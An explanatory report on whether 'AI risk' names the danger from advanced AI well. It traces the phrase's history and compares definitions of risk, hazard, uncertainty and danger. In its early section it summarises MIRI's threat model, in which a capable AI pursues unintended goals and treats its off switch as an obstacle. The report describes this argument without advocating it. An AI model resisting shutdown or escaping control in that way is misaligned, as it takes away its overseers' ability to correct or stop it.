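# Whether "AI risk" is the right name for the danger from advanced AI

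## Where the phrase "AI risk" came from and who objects to it

"AI risk" is a common name for the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will do catastrophic harm, up to and including human extinction. The phrase also covers many smaller harms, such as biased hiring programs and forged videos. People who agree that the catastrophic possibility is real and worth great effort to prevent still disagree about whether "risk" is the right word for it. To stay neutral, this report calls that possibility "the danger", without making any claim about how likely the harm is.

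### The danger

In the best-known account of the danger, AI becomes far more capable than people, it pursues goals that nobody meant to give it, and nobody can stop it. MIRI's *The Problem*, published in 2025, sets this out at length. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute.)

The argument starts from the claim that human ability is not a natural stopping point for machines. According to MIRI, programs that play the board game Go took only a year to go from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Hardware gives some reason to expect the same in other areas, since transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can add processors to a computer far more easily than evolution could enlarge the human skull. Researchers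 call an AI that far surpasses humans at nearly every mental task a superintelligence.

Developers build a modern AI system by running an automatic procedure that adjusts a large network of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing in its goals directly. They can check how the resulting system behaves, but that is different from knowing what goals it has. MIRI compares this with evolution, which favoured humans who passed on their genes and ended up with humans who like sugar and fat. Those tastes were a decent guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Researchers call it misalignment when an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

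MIRI argues that a sufficiently capable AI would treat its off switch as an obstacle, much as a chess program treats a good move by its opponent, because being switched off would stop it from reaching almost any goal it might have. The computer scientist Yann LeCun objects that superintelligent machines would have no intrinsic desire to preserve themselves. MIRI can accept this, because its argument assumes only that a system pursues long-range goals persistently and plans around whatever gets in the way. MIRI expects companies to build such systems because persistence makes them useful for long, difficult work. The dispute is therefore about whether future AI will pursue goals this way and whether its makers can choose those goals.

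Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thinks extinction is more likely to come from the combined effects of many AI systems, each doing roughly what its own user wants, than from one runaway machine. Pollution is a similar case, since people drive to work even though nobody wants dirty air. The blogger jbkjr, who wrote *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* in 2020 after hearing an interview with Critch, admitted there to having assumed until then that aligning each system with its user would be enough. A name that suits one machine out of control may not suit harm caused by many obedient machines together.

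### From a forum title to a one-sentence statement

The fear is much older than the phrase. In 1863 Samuel Butler wrote in a New Zealand newspaper that humans were creating their own successors and would in time find themselves "the inferior race". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that could design better machines and so leave human intelligence far behind. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, spoke of risk in a 1984 afterword to a science fiction novel, where he warned against leaving a powerful servant to work out for itself how to fulfil our wishes. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "existential risk". AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* follows him in defining it as the risk that something wipes out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or does drastic and lasting damage to what that life could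 become.

"AI risk" as the name for a whole subject seems to date from March 2012, when Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, began a series of posts on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012) was the first post. A later forum participant who searched for the phrase's origin found no earlier use that was more than offhand, and took Muehlhauser to have defined it as the risk of AI-caused extinction.

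Muehlhauser's first sentence sets "the risk of AI-caused extinction" beside the chance of a utopia that AI would build and people would shape, which explains the title but does not quite define the term. Further down the same page, the meaning already varies. One question on his list is how AI risk compares with other existential risks, where the phrase must mean something like extinction. Another, collected at a workshop, is how to recruit talented people to work on "AI risks", in the plural, and a third concerns the risk of an AI arms race. In one of the first replies, a reader asked whether the subject should be called "AI safety strategies" or "Singularity strategies", and preferred the second.

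The *AI risk bibliography (draft)*, posted on the forum that same spring, applied the new name to older work. It runs from Butler's article to papers still awaiting publication, and includes work that Good and Minsky wrote decades earlier. It leaves out most writing on machine ethics, except where an author discusses the subject in the context of AI as an existential risk, so the compiler clearly had the catastrophic meaning in mind. None of the listed titles contains the phrase "AI risk", and only four contain the word "risk".

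In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced workshops to learn about the "benefits and risks of artificial intelligence", the usual language of officials assessing a technology. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) welcomed the report that followed and praised the office for acknowledging "the ongoing discussion about AI risk". The office had used the plural "risks", balanced against benefits, while MIRI used the singular "AI risk" to refer to its own discussion of AI more capable than any yet built. A reader unfamiliar with the field would hardly have noticed the difference.

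The phrase "AI safety" has a similar history. According to jbkjr, Critch recalled that people worried about extinction adopted it as a euphemism around 2015 and 2016, when it was hard to talk about bad outcomes from AI at all. By 2020 he thought the euphemism had become a real problem. He had heard several people remark that self-driving car navigation "is not really AI safety", which sounds absurd if the words are taken literally, since preventing crashes is plainly a matter of safety. Critch also wanted "existential risk" to mean extinction alone, because people can agree on what extinction is far more easily than on which other futures would be as bad. Specialists were still settling their own vocabulary after the public had begun to hear it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has a glossary with "AI Risk" in its title but no entry for the phrase.

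Talk of AI risk reached its widest audience on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to Roose's *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also notes that leaders from Meta, where LeCun then worked, had not signed. The statement was less specific than a letter that Elon Musk and many others had signed two months earlier, which asked for a pause in AI development,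 as the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) recalled.

The sentence became known as the Statement on AI Risk, although the phrase "AI risk" does not occur in it. The drafters had a reason for specifying which risk they meant. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble, which observed that people were discussing a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI" and that it could be difficult to voice concern about the most severe. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, mentions both "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" and the risk that future AI could threaten human existence. His meaning is clear because he adds qualifying words each time; without them, "AI risk" covers both a false news story and human extinction.

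### Three senses of one phrase

The most careful attempt to sort this out is Lee Sharkey's article *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms*. He posted it on 1 October 2017 to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He found three meanings in use.

"AI risk" can mean one risk among many, as in "Voice-cloning fraud is an AI risk that every bank should plan for." In this sense, the phrase takes an article and has a plural. For Sharkey, these risks included accidents, deliberate misuse, and social effects of AI that works as intended, such as mass unemployment.

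"Risk" can also mean an amount, as in "Testing systems before release reduces AI risk." Here it is a mass noun, like "noise" or "debt", with no article or plural. The speaker is talking about how much risk there is and has not said where it comes from.

"AI risk" has become the name for one particular prospect, a catastrophic accident in which a very capable system with a badly designed objective does enormous damage that no one intended. People who know the field would understand the phrase this way in a sentence like "She left physics to work on AI risk."

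Sharkey called the last use inaccurate because speakers apply a term for an amount of risk in general to one particular risk. He found examples in the output of most of the main organisations then working on the subject, including MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, though he thought accurate uses were more common even there. He acknowledged that the short form is convenient, and that someone who believes nearly all the risk from AI lies in catastrophic accidents loses little by treating that part as the whole. The usage causes problems when listeners do not share that belief.

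People can seem to disagree about AI risk when they are using the phrase to mean different things. Suppose a researcher on a panel says that AI risk is exaggerated, and a consumer lawyer whose clients have lost their savings to cloned voices says that it grows every month. The researcher means that a superintelligence is unlikely to escape control in his lifetime, while the lawyer means that the total harm from AI is rising. These claims could both be true. If the two explained what they meant, they would either stop arguing or find a real disagreement, perhaps about how to divide public money between fraud and catastrophe. Sharkey believed that much of the public argument was of this kind. Most informed sceptics worried about small accidents and misuse, as did the people they were attacking, and the two sides disagreed only about the largest dangers, yet the sceptics kept telling the others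 that AI risk was the wrong risk to worry about.

The confusion can also make people think they agree when they don't, which is harder to spot. A minister and a campaigner may both promise to "reduce AI risk", then discover a year later that one was funding audits of loan software while the other expected research on controlling superintelligence.

Even the narrow sense has been used in different ways. Muehlhauser defined it as extinction caused by AI, by any route, while Sharkey's third sense covers only accidental catastrophes. A plague that an obedient AI designed on a tyrant's orders would fit Muehlhauser's definition but not Sharkey's. People on LessWrong later argued about this. Some wanted to reserve "AI risk" for technical accidents so that newcomers would stop thinking of killer robots, while others kept to the older, wider use. The 2023 statement refers to "extinction from AI" without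 specifying the route, which may have made it easier for so many people to sign.

### The objections

The complaint that "risk" is too weak a word comes mostly from people who think the harm is likely. MIRI, for example, calls extinction "the expected outcome" of building superintelligence with present methods, and introduces its account as one of "AI as an extinction threat". Others find the word falsely precise, because in its technical sense a risk comes with a probability. In 2012 a reader answering Muehlhauser's questions remarked that no other existential risk had such uncertain probabilities. Others think the word misleads people about the kind of danger, since they cannot tell from it whether to expect an accident, a crime or an act of war. This is why Sharkey wanted people to talk about "AI accidents" instead. Critics concerned with the harm that AI systems have already done consider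 talk of a future risk a distraction, possibly a profitable one, and the Los Angeles Times asked in its headline whether the extinction warning was a marketing ploy.

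## What "risk" means, and how it differs from hazard, uncertainty and danger

Sharkey's three senses of "AI risk" differ in which harms they cover. The word "risk" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to an event, a cause or a number. In ordinary English, a risk is a situation in which something bad may happen but is not certain to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) adds five technical senses. "Risk" can mean an unwanted event, as when lung cancer is called a risk that smokers face, or the cause of one, as when smoking is called a health risk. It can also mean a probability, as in a smoker's risk of about 50% that a smoking-related disease will shorten his life. In a fourth sense, it means the expected number of deaths. Finally, decision theorists call a choice a decision "under risk" when the chooser knows the probabilities.

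### Probability times severity

Professional risk analysts mostly use the word for the expected loss:

expected loss = probability of the harm × severity of the harm

When several harms are possible, they calculate this product for each and add the results. For accidents, they often measure severity by the number of deaths. Mathematicians have calculated such averages since the 17th century, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American report on nuclear power, introduced the name "risk" for them into risk analysis. Some analysts now accept only this meaning of the word.

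The formula lets people compare things that have little in common. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* mentions comparisons of nuclear energy with fossil fuels, which cause harm in very different ways. But *Risk as an Interdisciplinary Research Area* points out that analysts must first express every loss in one unit, such as money, life expectancy or death rates. The formula covers likely harms as well as unlikely ones, so a harm with a 90% chance is a greater risk than the same harm with a 1% chance.

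Suppose a factory has a 10% chance each year of an explosion that would kill 100 people, and a laboratory has a 0.001% chance each year of releasing a germ that would kill a million. Both have an expected loss of 10 deaths a year (0.1 × 100 for the factory and 0.00001 × 1,000,000 for the laboratory). An analyst who looked only at expected loss would pay the same to remove either risk.

Few people or governments would treat the two alike. Over a century the factory would explode about ten times and kill about a thousand people. Inspectors would learn from each explosion, and the town would probably close the factory long before the tenth. The laboratory would most likely go the whole century without a release, since the chance of any is about one in a thousand. Its average of ten deaths a year would never appear in any record, and if the germ did escape, no hospital system could cope.

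The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann described part of this reaction in *Risk* (2017), a reissue of a book from the early 1990s. He argued that people accept the result of such a calculation, if at all, only while the possible loss stays below what he called a "disaster threshold". Above that threshold, they refuse the gamble however unlikely the loss is. Subsistence farmers, who might lose their seed and be unable to plant again, avoid risks for this reason, and so do business owners who are short of cash.

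A defender of the formula could reply that these people are mistaken, or that the severity figure should reflect their fear. If an analyst counted a million deaths as more than ten thousand times as bad as a hundred, the formula would rate the laboratory as the greater risk. This keeps the formula, but the severity figure now includes a value judgement that no measurement can supply.

Expected loss is harder to defend as a measure of extinction risk. About eight billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of extinction has an expected loss of 80 million deaths. By this measure, it is as bad as the certain death of 80 million people, roughly the population of Germany. Many people would object that killing 80 million people would leave billions of survivors who could have children and rebuild, while extinction would leave nobody.

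The analyst can answer the objection by counting future people too, but then the result depends almost entirely on how many she assumes. If she assumes a trillion, the one-in-a-million chance has an expected loss of a million lives, and if she assumes ten trillion, the expected loss is ten million. If she sets no limit on the number, every probability above zero gives the same infinite product, and she can no longer use the formula to distinguish a careful policy from a reckless one. She also cannot treat the result as a long-run average, as the factory's inspectors could, because humanity can go extinct only once.

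### Uncertainty about objectives

Many organisations use a broader definition. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes a guide for managers called ISO 31000. The guide, ISO's *Risk management* (2018), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where an effect is a deviation from what people expected and can be good, bad or both. By this definition, a publisher whose novel sells ten times better than planned has encountered a risk. The European Union Agency for Railways repeats the definition word for word in ERA's *Risk*, an entry on safety management, although safety managers are presumably concerned mainly with bad outcomes.

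Under the ISO definition, managers may describe a likelihood in general terms instead of giving a number, which helps when nobody has good statistics. But the definition ties risk to someone's objectives, so for an AI company a late product launch counts as a risk just as a catastrophe does.

ISO's main definition of risk also suits a plan that might go wrong better than one that is likely to end in disaster. A note to the definition describes an effect as a deviation from what is expected. If people who shared MIRI's expectation of extinction read that note literally, they would have to say that the risk in building superintelligence is that humanity might survive. ISO surely did not intend this, and another of its notes allows that a consequence can be certain.

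### Hazard

A hazard is a source of possible harm, however likely or unlikely that harm is. A shark in the sea is a hazard. A swimmer runs practically no risk from it while she stays on the beach, but she runs some once she wades in, because risk depends on both the hazard and her exposure to it. Security specialists would not call the shark a threat, because they reserve that word for someone with both the capability and the intent to do harm.

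Engineers use the distinction between hazard and risk when they choose how to make something safe. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a factory uses flammable materials. Its owners can remove the hazard by replacing them with materials that do not burn. Or they can keep them and reduce the risk by removing anything that might cause a spark and installing fire extinguishers. Engineers prefer the first method because, as long as the flammable materials are there, an unforeseen chain of events can still start a fire.

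People who want nobody to build superintelligence are asking to remove a hazard, while people who want better controls on it are asking to reduce a risk. "AI risk" can refer to either, because in ordinary English "risk" can mean the cause of harm, as in "smoking is a health risk", as well as the chance of harm.

### Uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight wanted to keep "risk" for chances that people can measure. He complained that people used the word loosely for any uncertainty about whether something bad would happen. He proposed using it only where we know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with house fires. He called everything else uncertainty, which arises mostly when a situation is too unusual to group with similar cases.

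Knight needed the distinction to explain business profits. In the preceding chapter, on the *Meaning of Risk and Uncertainty*, he observed that a firm can turn losses into a fixed cost if it knows their probabilities. A baker who knows that two loaves in every hundred will burn adds a little to the price of the other ninety-eight, and his competitors do the same, so only uncertainty can lead to profit or ruin.

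Very few real cases are pure risk by this standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds clear examples only in coins and dice that everyone takes to be fair. Using a single probability for anything else is a simplification, which is reasonable for a machine part with a long record of use but much less so for a new design.

Even with a good record of past failures, people can misjudge a risk. If each of three safety valves fails one time in a thousand, the chance that all three fail together is one in a billion, provided the failures are independent. But if the valves are in the same hall, one fire can destroy them all, and the true chance may be far higher. Engineers partly deal with this problem by building bridges to carry two or three times the load they expect, which gives some protection against events nobody has assigned a probability.

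Knight wrote that when someone faces a single case on its own, whether the chance can be measured makes no difference to how they act, because they form an estimate and act on it either way. He thought that sensible people hardly ever see a decision as isolated in this way, unless their whole fortune or their life depends on it. Extinction seems to meet that condition for everyone at once. So if nobody can measure the danger from advanced AI, which is disputed, "AI risk" is the wrong name in Knight's vocabulary, but that alone would be no reason to do less about the danger.

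Everyday English also distinguishes uncertainty from risk by treating uncertainty as a state of mind and risk as a fact about the world. Someone who does not know whether grass snakes are poisonous is uncertain, but she is at no risk of poisoning because they are harmless. A person who is sure that AI could never escape human control can therefore consistently say that there is a great deal of uncertainty about AI but no risk.

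### Danger

Luhmann thought Knight's distinction had become "a sort of dogma", and he asked why people who did not need to explain company profits should adopt it. He instead called a possible loss a risk if people attribute it to their own decision, and a danger if they attribute it to something outside, such as the weather or another person's choice. A danger in this sense need not be large or likely.

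*Unlocking Luhmann*, a guide to his concepts, illustrates the difference between risk and danger with an umbrella. Before umbrellas were invented, getting wet in the rain was a danger. Now people who leave their umbrella at home take a risk, and those who carry one risk losing it. The same possible loss can also be a risk for one person and a danger for another. A company that builds a power plant takes a risk, while the people next door face a danger because they had no part in the decision. According to the guide, no statistics will persuade them that the danger is negligible. Similarly, smokers may accept the damage from their own cigarettes but object to polluted air, even if they know that smoking can do them more harm.

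The history of the word gives Luhmann some support. "Risk" appears in medieval documents and spread from about 1500, with important early uses in seafaring and trade, where contracts settled who would bear the loss if a ship sank. European languages already had words for danger, luck and adventure, so Luhmann assumed that people needed a new word for something these did not quite express. One early example is the Italian writer Giovanni Botero's maxim *chi non risica non guadagna*, "nothing ventured, nothing gained". English speakers, too, talk about taking risks but not about taking dangers.

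Yet English speakers do not separate "risk" and "danger" as sharply as Luhmann did, and they talk about the risk of an earthquake. In *The Semantic Distinction Between "Risk" and "Danger"* (2012), the linguist Max Boholm used a 100-million-word collection of British English to study how decisions figure in the meaning of both words. He found both similarities and differences in their use. Luhmann's distinction is therefore better taken as a proposal than as a description of how people talk. On his terms, a company that builds a very capable AI takes a risk and exposes everyone else to a danger, so "AI risk" describes the matter from the company's side.

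### Three test cases

The definitions give different results when applied to the same events. The table uses three examples: a flood-plain town with a 1% chance each year of a flood that would do £50 million of damage, an operation that nine in ten patients do not survive, and a £10 bet on the toss of a fair coin.

| | Flood plain | Operation with 90% mortality | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | £500,000 a year | 0.9 deaths per patient | £5, leaving aside the chance of winning |
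| ISO | Any departure from the town's plans, including silt that enriches its fields | Survival, if everyone expects the patient to die | Winning as well as losing |
| Hazard | The river, even if nobody lives beside it | The injury that surgery does to the body | Nothing that anyone would call a hazard |
| Knight | Risk, if the records are long and the river has not changed | Risk after many such operations, uncertainty at the first | Risk in its purest form |
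| Luhmann | Risk for those who chose to build there, danger for children who grow up there | Risk for a patient who consents, danger for one who is unconscious | Risk for the person who bets |

The coin toss is a perfect example of risk in Knight's sense, but it involves no hazard, so the two words aren't interchangeable. The operation shows that an expected loss means little unless you compare it with the alternative. If a patient will certainly die without surgery, the expected loss is 1 without the operation and 0.9 with it, so the deadly operation is the better choice.

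Doctors can correctly speak of "a 90% risk of death." But if a surgeon tells a patient facing those odds only, "There is a risk that you won't survive," he will greatly overestimate his chances of survival, even though her statement is true.

### Why "risk" can sound small

Linguists have studied how people use the word "risk", though mostly to answer a different question. *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security* (Boholm, Möller and Hansson, 2016) compared the everyday uses of those three nouns and their adjectives. According to its abstract, as posted in barfblog's *The trouble with meanings of risk, safety and security* (2015), numerical meanings are rare in ordinary language. People often call one thing riskier or safer than another, which suggests that they think of risk as a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the study as evidence that technical definitions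 have had almost no effect on everyday speech. A larger study, *Risk and Quantification* (Boholm, 2019), examined more than 16,000 uses of the noun in Swedish and English to see how far people use it quantitatively.

Counts of this kind can show that speakers seldom have a numerical probability in mind, but researchers would have to ask listeners to find out whether they imagine a low one. One sentence of advertising copy offers weak evidence that they do. The publisher's description of Luhmann's *Risk* mentions the "unexpected, unlikely, and detrimental consequences" of a decision. Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger does not require the harm to be unlikely, so the copywriter may have added "unlikely" because it seemed natural beside "risk".

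A likelier explanation is that listeners assume a speaker who knows something important will mention it. A surgeon who knows that nine in ten patients die could easily say, "You will probably die", so if she says only "There is a risk", her patient concludes that the odds are better than that. Philosophers of language call this kind of inference an implicature. It is not part of the word's meaning, because a speaker can cancel it without contradiction: "There is a risk, in fact a near certainty, that the cellar will flood."

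The suggestion that a risk is acceptable may also come from the link between risk and decision-making, which interested Luhmann. People take risks because they hope to gain something, and they talk of calculated risks and of things being worth the risk. Someone who hears that a company is taking a risk may assume that it has weighed the possible harm against a benefit, even if it hasn't.

In a full sentence, a speaker can prevent both misunderstandings by giving the probability or saying "grave risk". The name "AI risk" is too short to include either, so listeners have to judge for themselves how large the risk is.

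## The asteroid argument against the word "risk"

Some people argue that "risk" is too weak a word for the danger from advanced AI by comparing it to an asteroid. If astronomers found an enormous asteroid on course to hit the Earth, people would say that an asteroid was coming rather than talk about "asteroid risk". Asteroids are also used to make other points in debates about AI. Some sceptics have in mind an asteroid that will almost certainly never arrive, while the physicist Max Tegmark imagines one with perhaps a 10% chance of killing everybody. The argument about the name only works for an asteroid that will hit unless somebody stops it.

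### An asteroid that will probably never come

*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* is by an academic with a background in social science and national security who used to think of extinction by AI much as they thought of asteroid strikes. The reviewer believed a few experts could reasonably study it, but anyone who called it the main risk from AI was overreaching. Then the reviewer read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, and ended up "really just not sure". It helped that Yudkowsky and Soares proposed something that would cost technology companies money, because the reviewer had suspected that talk of extinction was partly a way to advertise how powerful AI was.

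The comparison is reassuring because large impacts are so rare. According to NASA's *Torino Scale*, a guide to how astronomers rate possible impacts, a collision that might threaten civilization happens once in 100,000 years or less often. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) explains the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that all natural dangers together must be small because humanity has survived so long. Humans have lasted about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1% chance of wiping them out in each century, their chance of lasting that long would be about two in a billion (0.99 to the power of 2,000). Ord estimates a one in 10,000 chance that natural causes will end humanity or permanently wreck civilization in the next hundred years. In *The Precipice*, he puts the chance from asteroids and comets at only about one in a million.

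Nobody can do the same calculation for superintelligence, because humanity has not lived through a single century with it. The asteroid comparison is therefore not evidence that extinction by AI is unlikely, and it seems apt only to people who already believe this.

Others compare AI to a remote asteroid impact to argue for more concern about AI. In *Which AI Risks Matter*, the economist Edoardo Campanella (2024) wrote that the emergence of an intelligence that could marginalize humanity was as plausible as a future asteroid strike or human evolution. Gizmodo's *Is artificial intelligence more of a threat to humanity than an asteroid* describes a group of futurists who consider AI much deadlier than asteroids. These writers have no reason to avoid the word "risk", since people commonly use it for an impact that might come sometime in the next 100,000 years.

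### Tegmark's asteroid

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an essay for TIME, Tegmark (2023) asked readers to suppose that astronomers had discovered a large asteroid heading for Earth, and that half of them gave it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Readers might expect humanity to rush to deflect it. He then cited a survey in which half of AI researchers said the same of AI, and complained that the most influential responses had been denial, mockery and resignation.

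The title refers to a 2021 film in which scientists have a workable plan to deflect an asteroid but cannot compete with celebrity gossip and lobbyists. Tegmark's essay lists excuses for ignoring the asteroid and answers the matching claim about AI after each one. When people say that superintelligence distracts from bias, surveillance and unemployment, he answers that he supports more work on all of these, but that climate change would be no reason to keep quiet about an inbound asteroid. When they say that superintelligence could be immensely valuable, he agrees, provided it shares human goals. He wanted a pause in training the largest models so that people could work out safety standards.

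Tegmark argues that the response should be in proportion to the danger, and his argument works even if the chance of extinction is only 10%. An astronomer who estimated exactly 10% would think humanity had a 90% chance of surviving, yet the expected loss would still be 800 million deaths. She could call this a risk without understating the danger, so the asteroid analogy doesn't support dropping the word. Tegmark himself writes of "superintelligence risk". *Max Tegmark's new Time article*, a post recommending the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sums it up with the remark that an asteroid with "a 10% risk of killing humanity is bad".

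### The argument about the name

The naming argument needs a worse asteroid. Nobody seems to have published it in exactly this form, but it can be reconstructed as follows:

1. When harm is the expected result unless someone acts, people name the thing that is coming and do not call it a chance.
2. Superintelligence built with present methods is such a case.
3. So "risk" misdescribes it.

The closest published argument uses a car instead of an asteroid. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) urges people who fear superintelligence to say so plainly. Among other things, it criticizes SB 1047, a failed California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. A commenter called Buck replied that people who worked on the bill were quite willing to call it ridiculous that the companies faced no rules to "help mitigate extreme risks from their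 work".

Soares found even that sentence timid. He replied that "risks" is a word for "tail possibilities", meaning unlikely extremes. He argued that someone who sees a car hurtling towards a cliff should shout "STOP" rather than suggest a talk about "gravity risks". He also thought the phrase let speakers avoid committing themselves, because they could treat the risks as tiny one day and large the next.

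Yet Soares does not avoid the word altogether. In the same discussion, he gave examples of brave and cowardly statements. One brave statement calls the race towards superintelligence "ridiculously risky". In another, the speaker says, "I'm not talking about a tiny risk", and adds that AI is the listener's most likely cause of death. He considers it cowardly for someone who believes the danger is substantial to speak of "tail risks" in "unlikely but extreme cases". His complaint is about understatement, which a speaker can avoid by adding a few words. The naming argument goes further and rules out "risk" even for a speaker who adds them.

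### How astronomers talk about impacts

The first premise is a claim about how people talk, so we can check it against how astronomers talk about asteroids. The International Astronomical Union adopted the Torino scale in 1999, mainly to help astronomers explain possible impacts to the public. Astronomers use it to rate an object from 0 to 10 by how likely it is to hit Earth and how much damage it would do, but not by how soon it would arrive.

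| Level | Heading | NASA's description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Hazard | The chance of a collision is effectively zero, or the object is small enough to burn up |
| 1 | Normal | A pass near the Earth that poses "no unusual level of danger" |
| 2–4 | Meriting Attention by Astronomers | A fairly close pass, with at least a 1% chance of collision at levels 3 and 4 |
| 5–7 | Threatening | A "still uncertain threat" of regional devastation or global catastrophe |
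| 8–10 | Certain Collisions | "A collision is certain" |

These descriptions do not use the word "risk". The wording at the top of the scale fits the first premise, since it describes the event rather than its probability. But the wording changes only when a collision is certain. An object with a 90% chance of destroying civilization would still be classed as "Threatening", as an uncertain threat, although anyone who trusted the figure would expect it to hit.

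Astronomers use "risk" freely. IAU's *Near Earth Objects* presents the Torino scale as one of two scales for determining the risk from an object, even though the scale's top level means a certain impact. Specialists use the other, the Palermo scale, to compare an object's chance of hitting with the average rate of impacts at least as powerful over the same period. A score of zero means the two are equal, and each point above zero multiplies the object's chance by ten.

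Asteroid Day's *Asteroids and the Formation of the Solar System* notes that both NASA and the European Space Agency keep lists of possible impacts based on the Palermo scale, and the European one is called the Risk List. It includes Apophis, an asteroid discovered in 2004, among those that were "once high risk". Apophis scored 1.10 on the Palermo scale, or about thirteen times the background rate. It also reached level 4 on the Torino scale, the highest rating so far, before further observations brought both scores down. Journalists use similar language, as in FOX Weather's *What is the 'Torino Scale' when it comes to asteroid impact risk?*

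A defender of the first premise can reasonably reply that astronomers call the objects on these lists risks because they expect practically all of them to miss. Nothing has ever rated above 4, so astronomers have never needed a term for a large object that is certain to hit. They would probably call it "the asteroid" rather than a risk.

Astronomers have also changed their wording to suit the outcome they expect. Until 2005, the Torino scale described objects at levels 2 to 4 as "meriting concern". Rayl (2005) quotes Richard Binzel, who devised the scale, as saying that the calculations stayed the same and only the wording changed. Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised* attributes the change to the fact that further observations nearly always rule out an impact, so the public kept seeing NASA predict one and withdraw the prediction the next day. Donald Yeomans of NASA compared this to a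 hurricane far out in the Atlantic, which might hit Miami until forecasters have enough data to rule Miami out.

In February 2025, astronomers' estimate of the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 rose to about 3%, then fell almost to zero within days. At its peak the asteroid reached level 3 on the Torino scale, according to the Florida radio station WOKV. The official description of that level already included a warning that new observations would most likely return the object to level 0.

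An estimate can rise and collapse like this without anybody making a mistake. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will pass somewhere along a line 1,270,000 kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so it covers 1% of the line, and the chance of an impact is 1%. More observations shorten the line to about 420,000 kilometres, with the Earth still on it, and the chance rises to 3%. Another night of observations shortens the line to 50,000 kilometres, the Earth is no longer on it, and the chance falls to zero. Even at 3%, astronomers still expected a miss, and "risk" was a good word for the danger.

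Outside astronomy, the first premise has clear counterexamples. Aid agencies say people are "at risk of starvation" when they will starve unless food arrives. Conservationists say a species is "at risk of extinction" when it will die out unless somebody protects it. Harm is the expected result in both cases, and the speakers use "risk" to ask for help.

The premise is more plausible for names of particular things. No doctor would call a tumour a "cancer risk". But people also use "risk" to name a whole subject, and such a name can still fit when the harm is expected or has already happened. A council's flood risk team does not need a new title when the river floods, because its members can say that there is a flood. If "AI risk" names a field of work, someone in that field can expect extinction and keep the name. The asteroid argument is stronger against the third use that Sharkey identified,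 in which "AI risk" refers to one particular catastrophe, as "the asteroid" refers to one particular rock.

### Who accepts the second premise

The second premise is MIRI's position, but many others who worry about AI do not share it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected several people's p(doom), their stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, put it at 99.99%. Elon Musk said around 20%, Geoffrey Hinton 10% to 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun called any figure a wild guess but thought doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people mean extinction by "doom" and others mean the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

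Of these people, only Yampolskiy expects the catastrophe. Musk, Hinton and Amodei think its odds are closer to those of Tegmark's asteroid, so "risk" describes their view well.

MIRI's claim is also conditional, because superintelligence, unlike an asteroid, will come only if people build it. Suppose a researcher thinks superintelligence built with present methods would have a 90% chance of killing everyone, but there is only a 30% chance that anyone will build it that way. She puts the chance of extinction by this route at 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%, so she expects humanity to avoid it.

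Whether the first premise covers her case depends on where the 30% comes from. If she is counting on governments to stop the companies in time, she still expects disaster unless someone acts, and Soares would want her to say that humanity is on course for it. If she thinks instead that present methods will never produce superintelligence, however hard the companies try, then humanity can escape this particular disaster without anyone intervening, and "risk" is the right word for the danger that remains.

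The naming argument is not circular in itself, and anyone who accepts both premises should accept the conclusion. But using the new name to persuade someone who has not accepted the second premise is circular. For example, a parliamentary committee hearing evidence on whether superintelligence would kill everybody would prejudge the question if it called its subject "the coming extinction". Courts avoid this problem by calling a person on trial "the accused" rather than "the murderer", however certain the prosecutor is.

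Buck raised a similar objection to Soares's advice. He argued that when a speaker treats a disputed claim as obvious, listeners may wonder whether the speaker takes them for idiots, and they find it harder to ask why they should believe the claim. Soares replied that he did not want anyone to pretend a claim was obvious. He said that people who put the chance of disaster at 25% and people who put it above 90% could both call it reckless that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing.

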